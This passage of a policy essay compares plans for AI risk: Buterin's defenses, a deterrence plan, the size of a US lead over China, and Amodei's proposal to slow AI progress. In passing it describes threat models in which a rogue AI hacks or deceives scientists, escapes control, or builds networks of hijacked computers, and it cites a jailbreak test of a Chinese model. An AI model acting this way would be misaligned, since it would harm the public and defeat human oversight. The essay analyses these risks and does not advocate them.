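A rogue AI without a body might have to hack a company or deceive a scientist before it could make a pathogen, so strong cybersecurity would also protect against disease. A terrorist who already has a laboratory can skip that step, so this argument works better against runaway AI than against people. Buterin's conditions for success also show that weak defenses in one domain can undo strong defenses in another, because his disease defenses fail if an attacker can hack them all or persuade people not to use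 them.

### Why the deterrence plan does not rely on defense

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea that wide access to AI would let defenders keep up with attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the failed American missile shield, as a precedent. Its failure is a fair warning against plans that need a perfect defense, though it doesn't prove that every defense will fail. They conclude that governments must restrict access to any AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction.

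The plan argues separately for each attacker that its defense is enough. It relies on threats of sabotage to restrain governments and on nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. For an AI that might escape control, it depends on preventing the escape. The plan warns that people may get only one chance, because nobody could return to a safer arrangement afterwards.

The first part requires states to leave some things undefended. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will build fortified datacenters. The other conditions are that each side knows the other is ready to attack its projects, and that reckless governments and extremists do not get advanced chips.

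The plan includes no estimate of how far these measures would reduce the risk, so the result can't be compared with Compton's three in a million. It has a clear fallback against states, moving up the escalation ladder. But each step up also makes a wider war more likely, which is one of the dangers the plan is supposed to prevent.

### How large a lead would be enough

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive in war. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States and its allies could lock in a similar lead over China, of 12 to 24 months, if they tightened chip controls, adopted AI faster and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their answers. It calls such a lead by 2028 "enormously advantageous" but doesn't show that it would be enough to protect anyone.

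The paper makes a stronger case for how to get a lead. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Yet American models were only "at least several months" ahead in May. Anthropic expects a larger lead to let democracies set the rules for AI and to ease the pressure on companies to skip safety work. It also says that a lead in model intelligence isn't enough without wide adoption, sales abroad and political stability, and that the competition has no end point. A country would presumably have to keep its lead for as long as the danger lasted.

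Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he raises questions that the published texts don't answer well. He asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, how large the lead must be and how long it must last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI does become powerful enough to outweigh these, he asks why we should assume that the United States would still control it.

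A lead over China could also help against criminals, many of whom will use whatever open-weight models are available. Anthropic reports a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. If such models were 12 months behind American ones, an operator that takes a year on average to install fixes would still have 37 percent of its machines exposed when the models caught up, or 14 percent if the lag were 24 months. Defenders would get that time only if no American company released the weights of a comparable model, yet the White House's AI Action Plan encourages American open-weight models.

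In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) changed the argument by calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can catch up. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI has begun to help build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a more capable system might do. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

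He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with the rest of the world. He believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well, but he insists that the slowdown must not let China take the lead.

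These aims are hard to combine. If the democracies worked at half speed for two years while China continued at full speed, they would gain one extra year and lose 12 months of their lead. An extra year or two would use up 12 to 24 months, which is the whole lead that Anthropic hopes to secure. A lead of only six months would be gone after one year at half speed. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

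This version of the case for a lead is more convincing because he says what the time is for. It also means that a lead isn't enough by itself, since the protection would come from the safety work. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation and argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. This gives the national-lead plans a fallback they previously lacked, but the US government would have to support it. According to Kumari, President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins."
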